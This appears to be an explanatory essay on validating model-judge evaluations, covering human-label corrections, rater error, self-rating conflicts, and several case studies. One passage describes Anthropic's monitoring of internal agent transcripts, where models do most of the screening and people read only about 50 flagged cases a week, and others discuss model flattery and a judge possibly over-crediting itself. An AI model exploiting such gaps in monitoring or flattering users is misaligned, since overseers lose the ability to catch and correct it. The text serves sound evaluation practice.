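The flattery team could use the judge's own verdicts as the two groups. About half of the 1,500 flagged transcripts are probably flattering, compared with about 5 percent of the 8,500 unflagged ones, so the flagged ones are harder to predict. The standard formula for dividing a sample implies that the team should give human raters about 60 flagged and 140 unflagged transcripts, where a random sample would contain about 30 and 170. This lowers the standard error from 1.9 to 1.8 points.

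The team must then weight the results by the size of each group. If people confirm half of the flagged transcripts and find flattery in 4.5 percent of the others, the estimate is 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 4.5 = 11.3 percent. Without the weights, the team would count about 36 flattering transcripts among the 200 and report 18 percent. It would also overestimate the judge's sensitivity, at about 0.82, because people read a larger share of the flagged transcripts. Checking only the flagged transcripts, as some studies of harmful answers do, would leave out every case the judge missed.

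Lee and colleagues suggest another way to divide the labels for teams that use the sensitivity-specificity correction. A team first collects about ten items that people labelled positive and ten that they labelled negative, then uses the judge's errors on these to decide how many more of each it needs. For the flattery judge, about 60 flattering transcripts and 140 others would reduce the standard error from 4.4 to 3.9 points. But people have to read transcripts to find the flattering ones, and at a rate of 10 percent, finding 60 would mean reading about 600. The method makes more sense for a team that already has a large labelled collection.

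### When correction fails

Every correction assumes that the labelled items show how the judge behaves on the rest. This assumption fails if people choose "interesting" transcripts to label or skip the long ones. If raters skip half the transcripts over 5,000 words, and the judge misses most flattery in long conversations, the judge will look better in the sample than it is on the full set. The calculated interval doesn't include this error. The team should choose transcripts with a random number generator and count any that raters couldn't finish.

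Tuning the judge's prompt on the 200 transcripts would also make the correction too small, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on other transcripts.

Collecting more human labels doesn't correct errors that raters make consistently. Suppose the true flattery rate is 12.5 percent, and raters overlook one flattering transcript in five but make no other mistakes. They report 10 percent, and a correction will bring the judge's scores closer to 10 percent even if the judge was right. Labelling 2,000 transcripts instead of 200 would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If raters overlook a fifth of the flattering transcripts from each assistant, the measured difference between the assistants shrinks by a fifth. If they overlook more of the new assistant's flattery because it is subtler, the human labels themselves contain differential error.

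Careless mistakes don't cancel out when a behaviour is rare. Raters who catch every flattering transcript but wrongly flag 3 percent of the others would report a rate of 12.7 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. Since the sample is small, the team may be able to afford two raters per transcript and an expert for the difficult ones.

A correction also depends on the form of the human labels. If raters had to choose one label for each reply, the corrected figure estimates how often they would pick "flattered". Guerdan and colleagues showed that this rate may differ from the share of replies that raters could reasonably call flattering.

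A team can also make the mistake of correcting one quantity and reporting another. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* adjusted judges' scores until their average matched the workers' average almost exactly, but the share of outputs workers would accept, calculated from those adjusted scores, was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Adjusting the acceptance rate directly removed nearly all of the error, though a constant that didn't use the judge's scores did about as well. If the flattery team scores replies from 1 to 10 and reports the share at 7 or above, it has to correct that share rather than the average score.

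### What to report

The four estimates for the flattery team run from 10 to 15.6 percent, so the team should fix its correction method in advance along with the judge and the prompt. Fiedler likewise warns against choosing the method with the most favourable result, and asks for enough detail that readers can tell whether a correction is trustworthy. For the flattery study, this means publishing:

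- the raw flag rate, the corrected rate and the rate from the human labels alone, for each assistant
- the number of human labels per assistant and how the team chose the transcripts
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each assistant, with intervals
- an interval for the difference between the assistants that includes the uncertainty from the human sample as well as from the judge's scores

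Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, or when they differ clearly between the assistants. The team could then base its main result on the human labels alone and use the judge only to find examples worth reading.

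## Judging a study that had no independent human review

Many studies report a model judge's scores with no human-rated sample to correct them, or with one that the researchers rated themselves. A reader can assess the results of such a study separately. Some may come from tests that a program ran and others from the model judge's scores, and the test results can be sound even if the scores are not.

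### An audit study whose reviewer was also a subject

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how many faults a model auditor finds in programs that another model wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions from specifications. Dong kept 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set, and 150 that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra then read each program eight times without seeing the hidden tests. It flagged 30 percent of the faulty programs and 16 percent of the correct ones at least once.

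These two figures are credible even though no person rated anything in this study, because the hidden tests determined which programs were faulty and Dong registered the plan before the first model call. The figures may not apply to larger programs or to code from other models.

Dong's explanation for the missed faults is less well supported. All three families of auditor missed the same 57 faulty programs. Two models rated these programs and agreed that in 44 cases the specification did not determine what the hidden tests expected, so a careful auditor might have had no way to know. One rater was the Claude agent that designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. It had written the rubric and was not blind to the hypotheses. The other was GPT-6 Astra, one of the auditors that had missed the 57 programs.

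An earlier classification, which used different definitions, had put 46 of the same 57 programs in another category, for cases that the visible tests hadn't covered. A third model later blamed the specification in 38 of the 57, but it used a different rubric and gave the same answer on only 7 of 11 repeated items. The best outside evidence is a list of 12 benchmark tasks that other researchers had separately named as badly specified. Eleven of these were among the tasks with faulty programs, and the two raters blamed the specification in 9 of those. That is encouraging, but it can't show how often the raters blame a good specification. A programmer could rate all 57 programs in under ten hours, assuming ten minutes each. Until someone does, the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

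GPT-6 Astra also reviewed every report, with access to the raw records. Each report took between 3 and 21 rounds. Astra found real errors, including software that had misread one model's results, and it recalculated figures well. It was much less reliable at judging whether the text claimed too much. The number of rounds is weak evidence of quality, because Astra always found substantive problems in the second-to-last round, some of which earlier repairs had introduced. Dong advises readers to treat any result that ranks Astra against other auditors as a self-assessment.

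The reviewer missed the most serious error. In one experiment, an auditor reread programs after a model had added a missing rule to their specifications. A software mistake showed the auditor the wrong program in 384 readings. The automated checks all passed because they tested only whether the program was the same in all conditions, which it was. The Claude agent eventually noticed that a program on its rating sheet returned the value that the hidden tests were supposed to reject. Dong corrected the experiment but doesn't know how many similar mistakes remain.

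Dong also tried to test whether the conclusions in the reviewer's instructions influenced it. A new prompt left out the claimed results, but its list of files included two that stated them, so the reviewer wasn't blind. This pass found six substantive problems that six earlier rounds had missed. Another ordinary round might have found them too, so the result justifies little more than running a proper test of blinding.

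### A causal study with a one-digit judge

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied whether models warn users that a correlation may not show cause and effect. Four models each answered questions about six business scenarios, ten times with each of two kinds of prompt, for a total of 480 answers. The academic prompt asked whether some data proved that AI had caused an improvement, while the practical prompt asked for management advice.

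Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the four models tested, scored every answer from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or more meant the answer named a specific problem, such as another change that could explain the improvement. Depending on the model, 92 to 100 percent of the academic answers scored 2 or more, compared with 7 to 18 percent of the practical ones. Okumura concludes that requests for practical advice suppress caution.

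Okumura scored 50 answers without seeing the judge's scores. He gave the same score as the judge on 90 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.786, and never differed by more than one point. But he had designed the rubric, and all 50 answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 in the practical condition, one of the eight combinations of model and condition.

Judge error still can't explain most of the gap for that model. Okumura and the judge disagreed on five of the 50 answers. Even if the judge had wrongly marked all five as incautious, correcting them would raise the practical rate only from 18 to about 28 percent, compared with an academic rate of 100 percent. Judge error could produce the rest of the gap only if the judge were badly wrong about the academic answers, which nobody checked.

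The prompts are a bigger problem than the judge. Okumura writes in the methods section that both conditions presented identical statistical content, but explains in an appendix that the practical prompts deliberately leave out the figures. For example, in one academic prompt, the user describes a department that held fewer meetings after adopting AI agents and asks whether the agents were the cause. In the matching practical prompt, the user says only that a company would like to adopt them and asks where to start. Each trial began a new conversation, so a model given the practical prompt had no correlation to question.

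One practical prompt did include the figures. It described a 40 percent fall in report-writing time at a consulting firm and asked how to judge whether to follow the firm's example. This scenario produced 34 of the 35 cautious answers in the practical condition. Three of the four models were cautious in all ten trials under both prompts, so they were no less cautious under the practical prompt when they had the data.

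Okumura explains this scenario differently, saying that its prompt asked how to judge a decision while the others asked for help carrying one out. That may be right, and a good adviser might question the benefits of AI even without figures. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because this prompt differed from the others both in what it asked and in including figures. Adding the figures to the other five practical prompts would test the explanations.

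The study supports the narrower claim that these models discuss causal problems when someone asks about causes, but rarely do so when someone asks for business advice without giving any data. This fits the results of a second experiment, in which 71 to 100 percent of the incautious answers became cautious after Okumura asked the models to reconsider their practical advice "from the perspective of causal relationships".

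### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that the share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

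The ratings use a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, an AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was rated AL3 or above, with 26 percent at AL4 and none at AL5, so at least 64 percent was at AL3. If another reader moved a tenth of that work from AL3 to AL4, the share at AL4 would rise to more than 32 percent.

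The growth is easier to believe than the exact figure. If the same judge rated both months, its result of less than 1 percent for February means that it wrongly promoted very little work then, and the same error rate can't account for 26 percent in August. But the error rate could have grown if August had far more work near the line between AL3 and AL4, or if employees had begun to describe Claude's part differently in their messages. As the judge, Claude may also give itself too much or too little credit.

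To support the 26 percent figure, Anthropic would need independent human ratings of a random sample of work from both months. The raters would need to see more than the Slack messages, because someone who writes "Claude handled this" may leave out an hour of human corrections. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It also planned to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams, so that they could monitor measurements like this one. The plan is good, but it came after the August figure.

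An outside assessment in November shows what such access can add. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used extensive non-public data to study how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

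Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's conclusions are still more independent than a self-rating. However, they are about something different from the 26 percent, since an AI could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up research by the same proportion.

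### What changes when a model validates the data

None of these three studies measured how its conclusions would change if people did the model's work instead. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) measured this for tests of grammar. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. A language model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. People normally check the pairs first, because native speakers sometimes reject the intended answer.

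Tang and Qu used 348 English sentence pairs, each rated by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each rated by 12. They counted a label as unsupported if no more than half of the raters chose the intended sentence, which happened for 19 English pairs and 112 French ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then judged the same pairs. The table compares the models and small groups of raters with the majority of the remaining raters.

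| Who checked the pairs | English: agreement | English: unsupported labels found | French: agreement | French: unsupported labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 86% | 50% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 93% | 49% |
| Each of three models | 94–95% | 9–20% | 90–91% | 38–46% |

In English, the models agreed with the majority slightly more often than five people did, but they found far fewer of the unsupported labels. A validator that approved every pair would have reached about 95 percent agreement and found none of them. There were only 19 unsupported labels in English, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

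When the models rated each sentence separately, they found more of the bad labels but also rejected many good pairs. Tang and Qu chose one such filter, based on Gemini's ratings, before they scored any of the models under test. In French it removed 426 pairs, 341 of which human raters had supported.

The filter disproportionately discarded valid questions that models tend to get wrong, which made the benchmark easier. Tang and Qu scored ten open models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that, among pairs people supported, accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those the filter rejected than on those it accepted (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). Removing all the rejected pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference.

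Human filtering also raises scores, because models do badly on pairs with bad labels. In French, scores were 3.4 points higher with the Gemini filter than with a human one, while in English the average was the same with both. In a later Dutch test, with the method fixed in advance, the rejected pairs were again harder, by 13.4 points, but the model-filtered and human-filtered scores were almost identical.

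The order of the ten models hardly changed under any filter, so a researcher could safely have used the Gemini filter just to find which model had the best grammar. But the filter would have made the models look closer to native speakers than they are, at least in French.

### What independent people add

People make mistakes too, but on different items from models. Tang and Qu tested this on pairs that one person rejected but most other people supported. The ten models scored 13.7 points lower on these than on other supported pairs. For pairs rejected by a validator model making the same kind of choice, the gap was 27.5 to 30.4 points. The validators' errors therefore matched the tested models' errors more closely than one person's did. The evidence is weaker in Dutch, where the difference from a single human rater was clear for only one of the seven validators.

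People who read the outputs can also notice faults that the rubric doesn't mention. Okumura's judge could return only a digit, so it had no way to report that a prompt contained no data. AI agents can notice such faults too, and one caught the wrong program in Dong's experiment. In another of Dong's studies, a model auditor flagged 12 of 74 research reports that were supposed to be free of faults, and 8 of its objections correctly identified mistakes in how Dong's team had built the reports. A judge that can write comments is therefore better than one that can't, as long as somebody reads them. An outsider is still useful because the people and agents who designed a study may share its assumptions.

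Local knowledge is harder to replace. In one French pair, 92 percent of Quebec raters preferred a sentence with "copinages" (favours between friends) to one with the English loanword "plugs". Six of the seven validators rejected the pair, although their instructions told them to answer as native speakers of Quebec French. Only two of the ten tested models preferred the raters' choice. The judges in Rwanda that missed the bias local clinicians saw may also have lacked local knowledge. Such knowledge can be specific to a group smaller than a country or the speakers of a language. *LLJ Cards*, a 2026 guide to using model judges, cites research in which people familiar with gang activity labelled social data very differently from people who weren't.

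A single verdict also hides disagreement. Half of the English raters preferred "James is pleasant to flee from" and half preferred "James is apt to flee from". None of the seven validators flagged the pair, so a benchmark that relied on them would mark one of these answers as wrong even though the raters were evenly divided. Running a model judge many times wouldn't necessarily reveal such a split, because its answers don't vary for the same reasons that people disagree.

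Finally, an independent reviewer can explain and defend a verdict. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it publicly disagreed with the company about the warning threshold. A model that scores transcripts can't negotiate access or defend its verdict when challenged. In one of Dong's studies, a model rater's prompt, raw reply and log were lost, so nobody can check how it produced its labels. Researchers could at least have asked a human rater, though the rater might misremember. Human review doesn't guarantee accountability either, because researchers can't go back and question an anonymous crowd worker.

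### When a study can do without human review

Human raters add little when a program can check the outcome directly, as Dong's hidden tests did. But someone still has to check that the tests are right. Dong also used SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. An independent expert audit had found that SciCode contained contradictory instructions and tests that reject correct solutions.

A program also finds only the errors its programmers thought to check for. In the study of research reports, Dong planted errors in 74 reports. A program that traced each number to its source found all 49 errors that made the files inconsistent, but none of the 25 where the same false number appeared in every file. The model auditor flagged 23 of these 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000.

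Nobody needed to rate these reports, because Dong knew which errors were in them. The same is true of models with planted behaviours, and of another study in which Dong planted faults in 140 data tables. A program written from the tables' documentation found 92 of the faults, the model auditor found 65, and together they found 112. The auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with shuffled results. A team can learn a lot about a judge's weaknesses this way without hiring raters, though planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

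A model can also do the first reading when a mistake does little harm. The builders of the French benchmark deleted the 426 pairs that Gemini rejected. If they had sent those pairs to human raters instead, people would have read a quarter of the benchmark and seen 85 of its 112 unsupported labels. The other 27 would have remained among the 1,267 accepted pairs, an error rate of about 2 percent that many benchmark builders would accept. The benchmark would also have kept its difficult valid pairs. Tang and Qu recommend using a model this way instead of deleting pairs automatically.

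Screening is less reassuring when a missed case could do serious harm. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week for further automated review, and that people read about 50 of the most urgent. BusinessToday reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. That is too many for people to read, so a model has to do most of the screening. But people can't learn what the system missed by reading the 50 most urgent cases it flagged.

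The available raters may also be unable to judge the work. Crowd workers couldn't reliably tell whether a physics calculation is correct, so a good judge would score badly against their votes. Dong cites a 2024 study in which models trained as critics found more bugs in model-written code than unaided people did, though the critics also reported some that didn't exist. A few specialists are more useful than a large panel for such work. If no specialist is available, people can still check parts of the judge's reasoning, such as by running the code it predicts will fail. Two of the auditor's 23 correct flags on the false reports rested on wrong calculations, and these errors would have gone unnoticed if the auditor had returned only a pass or a fail.

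### Questions to ask, in order

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose 45 questions for researchers who use model judges, sorted into five cards on the context, the criteria, the pilot phase, the final setup and the evaluation of the judge. Researchers should report the judge's version, settings and prompt, the date they used it, and how they turned its output into a score. They should also say whose values the criteria reflect, which papers often leave out.

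The cards make a study easier to check, but a study that meets this standard can still be wrong. Readers can see that most of Okumura's practical prompts contained no data only because Okumura published the prompts, model versions and dates. Chehbouni and colleagues also set no minimum level of agreement, because how much is enough depends on the task. A reader therefore has to decide which claims a study's answers support. It is most useful to start with problems that no amount of agreement could fix.

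1. Does the score measure what the headline claims? Read the rubric and a few outputs next to the prompts from every condition. If they don't fit the claim, the study can say only that the judge's scores differed between those prompts.
2. What decided each outcome? If a sound program did, or if the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the study can make claims about those tests without human raters. If a model did, the remaining questions matter much more.
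3. Did people rate outputs from this study, in every condition it compares? *LLJ Cards* criticises researchers for assuming that good agreement on one task carries over to another. With no human ratings, the claim should begin "according to this judge". With ratings from one condition, as in Okumura's study, the study can describe the judge's accuracy there but not its accuracy in the comparison.
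4. Who were the raters, and what did they know? If the researchers did the rating, the study can claim only that the judge shares their reading of the rubric. A claim about what users or clinicians would think needs independent raters from that group.
5. Did the judge have another role? A judge that is also a subject, or that helped to train or select one, can't support a ranking that includes that model. The study may still support claims about other models, if the judge has no similar connection to them.
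6. Could plausible judge errors produce the whole effect? Take the disagreements with human raters and assume that they all favour the study's conclusion. If a clear difference remains, the study can claim a direction, though perhaps not a size. Without human ratings, a reader can only compare the effect with the error rates of similar judges, which is much weaker evidence.
7. When did the researchers choose the judge, prompt and cut-off? If they registered them before seeing any results, the study can claim to have tested its hypothesis. If they tried several and don't report the others, the result is exploratory. *LLJ Cards* asks for the results of the pilot phase and the rule for ending it.
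8. What would happen if the verdict were wrong? A judge that passes most of these checks may be good enough to choose which transcripts people read first. Before a hospital adopts a system or a company declares a model safe on the strength of its scores, people who are independent of the developer should rate a random sample from every condition.
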